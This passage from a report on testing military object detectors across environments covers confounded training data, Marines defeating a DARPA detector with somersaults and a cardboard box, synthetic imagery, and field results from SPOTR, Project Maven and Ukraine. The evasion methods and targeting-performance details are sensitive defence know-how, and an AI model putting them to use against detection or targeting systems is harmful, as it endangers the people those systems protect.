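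Pinto recommends a low confidence threshold in operations, because an operator can check a civilian wrongly marked as a soldier, but a missed soldier could endanger the mission. That makes sense for reconnaissance. If the marks are used for targeting, the civilian's safety depends on whether the operator has the time and a clear enough picture to check.

### Soldiers from a video game

Photographs of soldiers taken from drones are hard to obtain, and some developers use computer-generated images instead. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) presents 7,985 images of tanks, drones, soldiers and civilians. The 982 soldier images come from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and the 2,644 civilian images from a public image library. Shatnawi chose the civilian images partly so that the civilians would look different from the soldiers. A YOLO model trained on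 the dataset reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 89.6%.

| Source of image | Soldiers | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video game | 982 images | none |
| Public image library | none | 2,644 images |

All the soldiers in this collection come from the game and all the civilians from the image library, so class and source are completely confounded, as viewpoint and place are in the French and Norwegian military videos. A detector that found every person, then labelled anyone drawn by the game as a soldier and anyone from the image library as a civilian, would make no labelling errors on this collection. In service, where every image comes from a real camera, it would label every soldier as a civilian.

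There is no evidence that Shatnawi's model works this way, and it may well have learned to recognise uniforms and weapons. The 89.6% figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the test images come from the same collection and have the same flaw. Shatnawi could test this by adding civilians from the game and photographs of real soldiers. If the model then labelled the game's civilians as soldiers, it would be responding to the game's graphics.

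Choosing civilians who look unlike soldiers causes a separate problem, because it removes the difficult cases. Even if all the images were photographs, a detector's score on the collection would overstate its performance in a region where police, guards or farmers wear green jackets.

### The Marines who went undetected

In the best-known story about people defeating a military detector, eight US Marines evaded software from Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the system's robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held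 a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The story comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which quotes Phil Root, then deputy director of a DARPA office. Other press reports do not independently confirm it. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, but its report relied on passages from the book that a journalist had posted on Twitter.

DARPA's own account of Squad X's work with Marines, *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), describes exercises at Twentynine Palms in California and doesn't mention the game. It may concern a different occasion, since a fir tree is unlikely to be found in that desert.

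Root is a good witness because he managed Squad X in 2019 and had no obvious reason to invent a failure in his own programme. His account makes the story better documented than the one about the tanks and the weather, which has no named witness to the failure. But it is still one man's recollection, and the published accounts leave out the date, the type of sensor, the confidence threshold and the share of normally walking Marines that the system detected on the same day. Without that last figure, a badly adjusted camera could explain the result.

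Eight successes are enough to show that the system was vulnerable to these tricks. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its chance of detecting such an approach is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. Because two pairs of Marines approached together, there may have been only six separate attempts, which raises the bound to 39%. Neither figure applies to ordinary intruders, because the Marines chose their methods to beat the system.

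The usual explanation, that the system had learned only what walking people look like, fits the somersaults but is less convincing for the box and the tree, which hid much or all of the body. Training on a wider range of movements might not have helped there, although a guard watching the same video would have noticed a cardboard box crossing the road. A system that reported any large moving object might also have raised the alarm, but with more nuisance alarms. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't represent what AI could do by 2023. The lesson from the volunteers' behaviour is more lasting, because once they had a reason to look for weaknesses, they found in one day what six days of walking had not exposed.

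### Surrendering, wounded and medical personnel

Staff who volunteer for a field test are usually healthy adults, and they usually stand, walk or run. Recordings of them are unlikely to show someone surrendering, a casualty on a stretcher or a medic treating a patient. The law protects these people from attack, so a detector's mistakes about them can be especially serious.

Wounded people may be harder to detect because they may be lying down, partly covered by a blanket or hidden by the people helping them. Two people carrying a third may look like one large object. Hinzmann, Stegemann and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning-based Human Detection for UAVs with Optical and Infrared Cameras*, labelled each person in their search-and-rescue images as upright, sitting or lying. With labels like these, a tester can calculate recall for people lying down as well as the average across all postures.

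However, if the only labels are "soldier" and "civilian", labelling a soldier with his hands raised in surrender as "soldier" counts as a correct detection. The label omits the surrender, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to shoot. Higher recall for soldiers wouldn't fix this. The software would need a separate label for surrender, or the operator would have to recognise it.

Medics often wear the same uniform as other soldiers, with an emblem on the arm or helmet. If a person 1.8 metres tall appears 60 pixels high, the smallest size in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study, an emblem 10 centimetres wide would cover about three pixels, too few to show a cross reliably. A detector could find this medic every time without being able to recognise the emblem.

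Surrender is hard to recognise in a single frame because it often involves a sequence of actions, such as putting down a weapon, raising both hands and walking forward slowly. Someone with raised arms could just as well be waving or climbing. A test would therefore need recordings of the whole sequence, as well as of similar movements that don't mean surrender.

Some developers have tried to build software for these cases. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian system designed to recognise signs of surrender and injury, non-combatants and protected symbols, and to warn an operator that a person or object must not be attacked. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios for it, and lawyers, ethicists and engineers turned the rules into a 70-page framework. This shows that developers can include protected people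 in the specification from the start, but not that the software recognises them reliably. Roberson and colleagues wrote that further testing and evaluation would provide a robust review.

Volunteers can act out some of these situations, as people in the NOMAD recordings did when they lay down or pretended to need rescue, but the company still has to report the results for each group separately. If surrendering soldiers made up 1% of all appearances and the detector missed every one of them, overall recall would fall by no more than one percentage point. That drop would be too small to detect in the airfield test, which has a margin of 4.3 points.

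## Simulated and synthetic images as a substitute for new sites

If the company can't film a surrendering soldier or a snowstorm in the buyer's region, it can generate images of them instead. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, point out that artificial images can show rare and dangerous situations that real test sets hardly contain. A tester can also change one factor, such as the weather, without changing the rest of the image. In a simulated scene, the position of each object is already known, so the software can draw the true bounding boxes itself.

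Simulated images would solve some of the problems described earlier. A simulator could fly a virtual drone over the Norwegian site, which nobody filmed from the air, or send the same figure down the same path in fifty different outfits. But it is hard to know whether a detector would respond the same way to the real scene.

### Rendered, generated and filtered images

Developers make a rendered image by building a scene from 3D models of the ground, buildings, vehicles and people. A program such as a game engine then calculates what a camera would see. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes this as the traditional way to make artificial training images of military vehicles. Rendering gives the developer full control, but someone has to model everything in the scene.

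A neural network trained on a very large number of pictures can generate a new image from a written description or edit an existing one. This requires no 3D models, but the network can get objects wrong. When Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used such networks to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles, some gun barrels grew and others disappeared.

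The cheapest option is a filter, which changes the pixels of an existing photograph by a fixed rule, for example to add blur, haze or a green tint.

### Filters that imitate other cameras

In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) used filters to make four versions of KIIT-MiTA, a collection of 1,700 drone photographs of soldiers, tanks and other military objects. They trained a separate YOLO detector on each version. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the mAP was 0.603 for greyscale, 0.680 for "thermal vision", 0.694 for mild fog and blur, and 0.701 for "night vision". They concluded that night vision is the best choice when accuracy matters most.

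However, all four versions came from the same ordinary photographs. The thermal filter converts a photograph to greyscale, stretches the contrast and gives each shade of grey its own colour, so that bright areas look hot. A white car that has been parked all day therefore looks hot and a black car with its engine running looks cold, when a real thermal camera might well show the opposite.

The filter can't add information that the greyscale image lacks, so the gain from 0.603 to 0.680 can't come from new information about heat. It could come from the stretched contrast, the way the network handles colour, or chance differences between training runs. The filtered versions also contain no new places or people, so however many filters the company applied to its airfield frames, it would still have 40 recordings of one airfield.

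The case for using filters to imitate bad weather is stronger. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared scores on filtered images with scores on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.86, depending on the measure. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) made a similar comparison and concluded that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions.

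That conclusion may be reasonable for ranking models, but it goes too far for approving a detector. The correlation would be just as high if every model scored 30 points lower in real fog than in filtered fog. The comparisons also used models that label each pixel rather than draw boxes. The ACDC scenes resemble those in the original photographs, so the comparisons provide little evidence about new kinds of places.

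### Artificial images in training

A network can learn to imitate a thermal camera more closely than a fixed colour rule does. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained networks on matching colour and infrared images from three drone collections. They then converted colour images from two other collections into synthetic infrared images and added these to a vehicle detector's training data. On real infrared images from those two collections, the best method raised the detector's mAP from 50.8% to 60.1% on one and from 25.6% to 38.4% on the other. Training on real infrared images from the same collections still gave better results. They explain that a colour image can't fully determine the infrared one, because it doesn't show engine heat or how warm an object was earlier.

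This is good evidence that the converted images help in training. Eker and colleagues measured the improvement on real infrared images, so their result does not show that converted images can replace real ones in a test.

Stein and colleagues' experiment shows why training on synthetic images is so different from testing on them. Their detector had an mAP of 86.6% on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8% on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones. Adding generated camouflage to the training images raised the mAP on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9%. Drawing black bars across the training photographs instead raised it to 62.6%, although the bars look nothing like camouflage. An unrealistic image can therefore be useful in training as long as it improves the detector, but a test image has to cause the same errors as the real scene. A score on vehicles behind black bars would be a poor estimate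 of the score on vehicles under nets.

Generated images may also be least reliable for unfamiliar objects, which are the ones a tester most needs images of. Stein and colleagues' networks imitated branches and nets well, but not multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Training on the better network's first images lowered the detector's mAP on this camouflage from 75.4% to 70.9%. After that network had learned from 14 real examples, its images raised the mAP to as much as 79.8%. A network trained on few images of the clothing worn in the buyer's region could have the same problem.

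### Thermal drones and SimD3

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, compared training on a large artificial collection with training on just 100 real images. They placed 3D drones in front of generated backgrounds to make 20,000 thermal-style scenes, and tested detectors on 3,000 real thermal images. The largest version of RF-DETR, one of the three kinds of detector they used, had these scores:

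| Training images | mAP, IoU 0.5 | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 synthetic | 0.880 | 0.463 |
| 100 real | 0.972 | 0.698 |
| 20,000 synthetic, then 100 real | 0.976 | 0.713 |

A detector trained on 100 real images outperformed one trained on 20,000 artificial images. The gap was much smaller at the lower IoU threshold, which suggests that the detector trained on artificial images found many of the drones but drew less accurate boxes around them.

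All nine models in the study scored higher when trained on both kinds of image than on real images alone. The gain was between 0.015 and 0.063 for eight of them, and much larger for the ninth, which had almost completely failed with 100 real images. Liiv and colleagues trained each model only once, so a gain as small as 0.015 could be due to chance, but the fact that all nine improved is more convincing. They also used the 3,000 real images to choose the best version of most models during training, which may have raised the scores slightly.

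The artificial images were weak even though, by one measure of how many distinct scenes a collection contains, they were more than three times as varied as the real test images. The artificial drones were almost uniformly bright, while real ones heat up unevenly, and the simulation left out the way a thermal camera adjusts contrast from scene to scene. Liiv and colleagues warn against treating their results as proof that the detectors would work reliably in service.

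In *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) used a game engine to render a dataset of 178,639 images, also called SimD3. The images show 15 drone models, some carrying parcels or guns, along with birds, fog and snow in seven virtual environments. The team trained a standard YOLO model and a modified version, first on SimD3 and then on SimD3 combined with DUT-AntiUAV, a collection of real photographs.

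| Trained on | Tested on | Standard mAP | Modified mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimD3 | SimD3 | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| SimD3 and DUT-AntiUAV | DUT-AntiUAV (real) | 0.645 | 0.823 |
| SimD3 and DUT-AntiUAV | VisioDECT (real, unseen) | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| SimD3 and DUT-AntiUAV | LRDD (real, unseen) | 0.232 | 0.379 |

A buyer who saw only the high score on simulated images in the first row would expect an almost perfect detector and have no warning of the drop on the unseen collections. The simulation may not account for the whole drop, because the unseen collections may be harder and VisioDECT's images have a much lower resolution.

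Pandat and colleagues conclude that SimD3 makes detectors more robust when combined with real data. Their results can't establish this, because they didn't train a detector on DUT-AntiUAV alone for comparison. SimD3 may have raised, lowered or had no effect on the scores on the unseen collections.

### Comparing a simulator with reality

An inaccurate simulator can mislead testers, according to a review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. If the simulated world is too easy, it hides failures that would occur in the real one, and if it contains unrealistic details, it can cause failures that would never happen outside the simulator. They add that making simulated images look more realistic doesn't show that simulated and real tests would lead to the same conclusion.

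To check for this, testers can film a real scene, build a simulated copy and run the same detector on both. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024), in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, did so at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They used vehicles on public roads because matching real and simulated images were available. The first data set was KITTI, filmed from a car in Karlsruhe, Germany, with a frame-by-frame virtual copy of five scenes. These are the APs of the larger of two YOLO models, at an IoU threshold of 0.25:

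| Scene | Real | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Intersection, mostly stationary camera | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Highway | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The forest road was the easiest scene and the urban road the hardest in both the real and the simulated images. But a detector can have the same AP on two sets of images and still make different errors. On the urban road, AP was 0.50 and the detector missed 33% of vehicles in both sets, yet 56% of its detections counted as false in the real images and only 36% in the simulated ones.

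Fokkinga and colleagues inspected the images and found that some of the "false" detections were real cars that the annotators had not labelled. The virtual copy also lacked some of the vehicles in the real scenes. Testers therefore have to examine individual errors before attributing them to the simulator or the detector.

For the second data set, TNO filmed an intersection in Eindhoven and built its own simulation of it. The same YOLO model had these APs:

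| Condition | Real | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

From a dry day to a rainy night, the AP fell by similar amounts in the real images (0.18) and the simulated ones (0.14), but the separate effects of darkness and rain differed. In the real images, the AP fell by 0.03 with darkness alone and by another 0.15 when rain was added at night. In the simulated images, it fell by 0.17 with darkness and rose by 0.03 when rain was added. A tester who changed one factor at a time in this simulator would have blamed darkness for the drop, although most of the drop in the real images came with the rain.

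The real figures are uncertain too, since each comes from 60 frames of a single 15-minute video. Differences in traffic between the videos could explain part of the disagreement.

Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to judge a simulator without labelled real images. They compared how the detector's confidence changed with a vehicle's position in the picture, which requires no ground-truth boxes. In most cases the real and simulated patterns differed, even in some scenes with similar APs. They concluded that nobody had yet found a way to validate simulated test data without real data. This is a problem for the buyer, who is interested in simulation because there are no real images from the new region.

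### Whether agreement carries over to another site

The company could build a virtual airfield and adjust it until the detector's simulated recall matched the real 96%. That match would be weak evidence that a virtual town could predict recall in a real one, because the company would have tuned the simulator to produce it. A fairer test would be to stop adjusting the simulator, use it to predict recall at a second real site, and only then film there to check the prediction.

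The KITTI results show how uncertain such a prediction can be. In the five scenes, the real AP minus the simulated AP was 0.12, 0.00, −0.03, −0.02 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The earlier formula for a new site gives a 95% prediction interval of about −0.16 to 0.21 for the difference in a sixth scene. If the simulated AP there were 0.60, the interval for the real AP would be about 0.44 to 0.81.

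Even that range applies only to this detector, on another scene of the same kind, filmed with the same equipment and simulated in the same way. For the smaller YOLO model, the difference was 0.15 instead of 0.12 in the crowded urban scene, and 0.11 instead of 0.05 on the highway.

### Claims that simulation can support alone

Simulation can show, without real images, that a detector's output depends on a particular feature of an image. If the detector finds a virtual person in a green jacket but misses the same person in a brown one, the jacket's color caused the miss, because nothing else changed. Only real images can show how often that would happen with real jackets.

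Simulation can also help testers decide where to look for failures. Fokkinga and colleagues recommend using it to push a detector to its limits, for instance with heavier motion blur or darker scenes, and to find difficult conditions in which testers should then collect real images. A simulated failure is worth investigating, but it is weaker evidence than a failure at a real site because the simulator may have caused it.

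The buyer needs real images from new sites to support any claim about recall or false alarms at those sites, or the claim that performance varies little between sites. Rendering more towns doesn't remove this need. If a detector passes in 59 virtual towns, the buyer can't conclude that it would fail at no more than 5% of real ones, because all 59 share the same software, 3D models and mistakes about light and heat.

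## Field trials and reports from service

In a field trial, the detector processes data from a real sensor that moves, shakes and gets dirty. Its results travel over a communication link to an operator, who has limited time to act on them. Stored images leave out most of these conditions, and simulators reproduce only some of them.

### What the field adds

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, was first deployed in Somalia. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, described that deployment in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software examined each frame separately, so the box around an object disappeared whenever the software missed it in a frame. A detector with a per-frame recall of 80% might look respectable on a dataset,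 but on video at 30 frames a second, its box would be missing from about six frames every second. The software in Somalia also marked far too many things and was hard to connect to the older computer systems in use, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

Someone who understood the analysts' work then joined them and helped to adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software eventually detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. The story about the bushes alone would therefore give people far too high an opinion of the software.

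Sensors also cause problems. Manson told The Wire China that a single drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking on a drone boat. Adding a second camera might help more than improving the detector.

Time pressure affects the operator. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Operators who approve nearly everything catch few errors, and testing the detector alone can't show whether this is happening.

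### SPOTR at a scout camp

*Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021) is one of the few published field trials that give the place, the number of people and the distances. Clark, a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested SPOTR, a program from the drone maker AeroVironment that detects people, weapons and vehicles. The aim was to put it on small drones to warn special-operations teams of approaching threats. The program had to have a 90% chance of detecting a person 300 metres away by day.

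The field phase took place on 18 May 2021 at a Boy Scout camp in Haymarket, Virginia. AeroVironment's engineers ran it with a small quadcopter and a wide-angle camera, while Clark's team watched over Zoom. Three people, two carrying mock rifles, moved around in three areas of the camp. The drone climbed five metres at a time, and the team compared the number of people detected with the number visible in the video.

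| Distance from drone | Found on gravel | Found in grass, scrub and trees | Found near buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 25 m | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 30 m | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 35 m | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 40 m | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

SPOTR was required to reach 90% accuracy at 300 metres, but it never found all three people from more than 30 metres away. Clark still concluded that it met the requirement for accuracy, though not the one for range.

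Three people are also too few to establish a 90% detection rate at any distance. If each person counts as an independent trial, detecting all three shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of detection is above 37% (0.05^(1/3)). Combining the three areas gives nine detections out of nine at 20 metres and raises the bound to 72%, but those trials were not independent because they involved the same three people on the same day. Showing a 90% rate with the same confidence would take 29 independent detections without a miss.

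In the second area, SPOTR found people reliably while they walked on the grass, but detection became much worse once they entered the scrub, even at 20 metres, despite the perfect scores at that distance. Clark gives no count of false alarms for the field phase.

Some of Clark's summaries are more favourable than the measurements. A table that compares the results with the requirements lists 25 metres as the range at which SPOTR reached 90% in the second area, although it found only two of the three people there. Clark also puts the range of accurate detection in open areas at about 40 metres, although SPOTR found nobody on the gravel at that distance.

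The camera explains much of the short range. AeroVironment's engineers estimated that SPOTR needs 25 to 35 pixels per metre, and the number a camera provides is inversely proportional to distance. Extending the range from 30 to 300 metres with the same number of pixels would therefore take a lens with ten times the magnification. From 300 metres, the camera would cover a strip of ground no wider than it did from 30. Clark expects a better camera to help, but warns that a narrow view could leave the team less aware of its surroundings.

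Clark had already tested SPOTR in a simulated copy of a Marine Corps training town, and judged that it performed comparably there and in reality when the camera settings matched. The figures only partly support this. At 40 metres, SPOTR found 0% of people in one simulated zone and 77% in another, compared with 0%, 0% and 33% in the three areas of the camp. SPOTR did much worse with weapons in the simulator than in the field. It detected none of six in one simulated zone and two of up to 13 in the other, but found all the mock rifles in the field from 10 metres.

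In the simulator, SPOTR's range fell by about half when the team moved it from a powerful laptop to the kind of small processor that drones carry. Clark attributes this to the lack of computing power and suggests looking for a faster processor. But the team had also switched from a model for people and vehicles to one for people and weapons, so a faster processor might not restore the range.

### A real-time detector tested on YouTube images

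Some studies sound like field trials but aren't. In *Optimizing Performance of Real-time Detection and Classification for Military Personnel and Weapons* (2024), Parcell, Choi and Starling trained a YOLO detector at the US Military Academy to find people and guns. They trained it on 4,000 images and tested it on 1,000, all from a public collection taken from 343 YouTube videos. The study therefore has no test site and no measured distances.

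Changes to the detector's training raised recall from 73% to 87% for people and from 50% to 66% for guns. The main changes were starting with a network that had already learned to recognize everyday objects and varying the size of the training images.

These figures may be too high even for YouTube videos. The collection has about 15 images per video, and Parcell and colleagues don't mention keeping all the images from a video in the same set, so images from one video may be in both the training and test sets. They also chose some settings by how well the detector did in testing. Every image contains a person, a gun or both, so the test has no empty scenes in which to count false alarms.

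Their terminology could also mislead a buyer. They use "false positive rate" to mean one minus recall, which is 13% for people. This is the miss rate, but the term normally refers to false alarms.

Parcell and colleagues suggest that the detector could reduce the number of people needed to watch surveillance video. That may be true, but only a test that includes operators could show it. The team is more cautious about combat because the training images contain little variety in uniforms, so the software might mark friendly soldiers as threats. The team would have an operator assess each alert.

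### The recogniser that was confidently wrong

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report in Defense One, the program had done well under perfect conditions. It first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and that it had put its own accuracy at 90%.

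An operator who trusted that confidence would have expected 90 correct answers in every 100 but received 25. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which mattered most. The angle alone might have been enough to cause the errors, since Shaya's radar networks averaged only 26% when the viewing angle was 45° from the nearest one in training.

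Simpson is a good source, since he described a failure in his own service's research. But the report doesn't give the number of images or explain how the testers defined a correct answer, and "maybe about" suggests that he was speaking from memory. Later retellings have changed the story. In 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One described only a test with data from a second sensor. The case is good evidence that a recogniser can fail badly while remaining confident, but it isn't a measurement of performance in service.

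### The Project Maven figures

Maven's accuracy figures are probably the best known for military recognition software. It correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times repeated these figures in 2026 and attributed them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. That report was probably Manson's magazine article on Maven. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had shown her the system in about 2023.

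The figures therefore describe software that developers have since had years to retrain. They also lack the details needed to interpret them. "Accuracy" could mean recall, or the share of detected objects with the right label. The analysts may not have seen the same images as the software or had the same amount of time. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% figure may come from a later test, but her account is a reason not to treat the 24-point gap as exact.

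The corps developed the current system, Maven Smart System, through a series of at least ten exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in late 2020, according to C4ISRNET. So the armed forces have probably collected far more evidence than these three percentages.

*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's 2026 book, says the book describes models whose success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

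In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow, and they couldn't tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off. The US military then gathered new satellite images, including some of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, after which the scores began to recover.

Ukraine is the more informative case because scores rose after retraining, which suggests that unfamiliar conditions caused at least part of the drop. If the new images had just been harder, with smaller objects or worse light, retraining might have helped very little. But Manson doesn't say how high the scores rose, and retraining took time that an army may not have at the start of a war.

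Although the book is newer than the Bloomberg report, these regional figures seem to be older, since the problems in Ukraine arose early in the full-scale war that began in 2022. Public accounts of newer work are vaguer. In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms to recognise them. Manson says accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be".

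Accounts of Maven's use in 2026 tend to report how many targets were struck. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits the system with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That number doesn't show how many of the targets the software had identified correctly.

Failures in service can be just as hard to interpret. On the first day of that war, a US missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped to select the school as a target. Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed people rather than AI, citing outdated information in the targeting data. If they are right, a detector with perfect recall would not have prevented the strike, because the error was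 in the record of the building's use.

### Experience from Ukraine

In 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that its Avengers platform could identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. In August 2026, the defence publisher Janes reported that, by the ministry's figures, a detection system trained with the platform was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and still finding 70% of targets.

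The number of streams had roughly doubled since 2025, when *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, also described daily updates to the training data. Recall is unlikely to have stayed at exactly 70% through these changes. The ministry may be repeating an old measurement or rounding a new one.

The meaning of the 70% is also uncertain. Nobody at the front has a complete list of enemy vehicles, so the figure is probably the share that the software detected of the vehicles people could find and label in recorded video. Vehicles that neither people nor the software noticed would be left out.

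The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* gives a count of detections. If all 12,000 were correct and made up 70% of the visible vehicles, about 17,000 vehicles were visible. But the count may include false detections, and it may include the same tank more than once if several drones filmed it.

According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light. The site gives no separate recall for these conditions. But Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate what such software can do. Still, this is one person's estimate, and he wasn't describing Avengers.

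The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles in the open and 40% of camouflaged ones. If 60% of the vehicles are in the open, its recall is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. If only 10% are, its recall is 45%. Matviyuk himself thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, where vehicles aren't camouflaged.

CSIS's independent assessment, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found significant progress towards partial autonomy but concluded that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. A recall of 70% may be very useful under those conditions, because a person can reject false detections and other drones may find some of the vehicles the software missed, but it doesn't show that the software could choose targets alone.

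### Trials announced in 2025 and 2026

Government announcements often describe a trial's size in detail but not its results. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* (2025) reports that about 200 scientists, together with military and industry staff, spent five days at Portland Harbour on the south coast of England recording visual, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft. It gives no accuracy figure, but that is not a sign of failure, because the trial was meant to collect data for developing and validating recognition software.

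If several sensors recorded the same scenes at the same time, testers could use the data to compare the sensors in the same place and weather, as Lenhard and colleagues did with two thermal cameras. But the trial covered only one harbour in one week.

In September 2026, a drone that looks like a crow and flaps its wings evaded detection at Edwards Air Force Base in California's Mojave Desert. Nieberg (2026), in *Drone built to look like bird evades detection in Air Force exercise*, reports that the drone's maker, Ornadyne, was testing it against other companies' detection systems for the first time. An Air Force photo caption confirms that the drone imitated a bird's flight well enough to deceive modern radars. One of the company's founders claims that it can also deceive people. Nieberg doesn't give the number of flights, the distances or the share of ordinary drones that the same systems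 detected that day.

The result might reflect a deliberate choice by the makers of the detection systems. If 500 birds fly past a site each day and the operators can tolerate 15 nuisance alarms, the system can raise an alarm for at most 3% of them. Any filter that achieves this also makes the system more likely to miss a drone that moves like a bird. To judge the trade-off, a buyer would need the detection rate for the bird-shaped drone and the number of alarms from real birds at the same setting.

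The event was one of a series called "Game of Drones". *Edwards launches “Game of Drones” to help deliver Drone Dominance* (Kohler, 2026) reports that the first, in December 2025, brought six companies to a dry lake bed at Edwards. A dry lake bed has space to fly drones but few trees or buildings to hide them. As with the Marines who evaded DARPA's software, one clear evasion proves that the weakness exists but doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

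*Rapidly Developed Counter-Drone Prototype Succeeds at NATO’s Bold Machina* (Linehan, 2025) describes a drone detector's first field tests at sea, aboard a Dutch navy boat. Success in these tests is useful evidence that the equipment works on a moving boat, but it doesn't establish a miss rate.

### Why these reports give no failure rate

Secrecy is one reason so many details are missing. A list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help an enemy avoid it. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. UNITED24 Media reports that developers in Ukraine send their code to a secure platform, where the models are trained, and never handle the footage themselves. This protects the data but makes it hard for outsiders to check a figure such as 70%.

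Companies and armed forces also choose what to announce, and journalists choose what to report. Suppose 20 of 100 trials fail. If companies publicise half of the successes and one in 20 of the failures, the public will hear of 40 successes and one failure, an apparent failure rate of 2%. If journalists instead report half of the failures and one in 20 of the successes, the public will hear of ten failures and four successes, an apparent rate of 71%. The true rate is 20%. Collecting more reports of either kind wouldn't correct the error, and combining the two kinds would help only if someone knew how many trials had gone unreported.

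A complete list of trials, drawn up before anyone knows the results, would solve this. Canada already has part of such a system. For a 2027 trial of drone detection in a city, the Government of Canada's *CUAS 2027 (Urban) Test Plan Instructions* require each company to submit a workable test plan before it can take part. Companies can place their sensors at ground level, on a middle or high balcony, or on a roof, and the organisers provide an opposing team. If the organisers also published the outcome of every plan, including trials that companies abandoned, readers could calculate a failure rate for that city.

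## How to design a test programme for more than one environment

Published trials can't show how the detector will perform in the new region, so the buyer has to plan its own tests. The order of the steps matters because some decisions, such as where to set the pass mark, are worth little if the testers make them after seeing the results.

### Writing the operating domain

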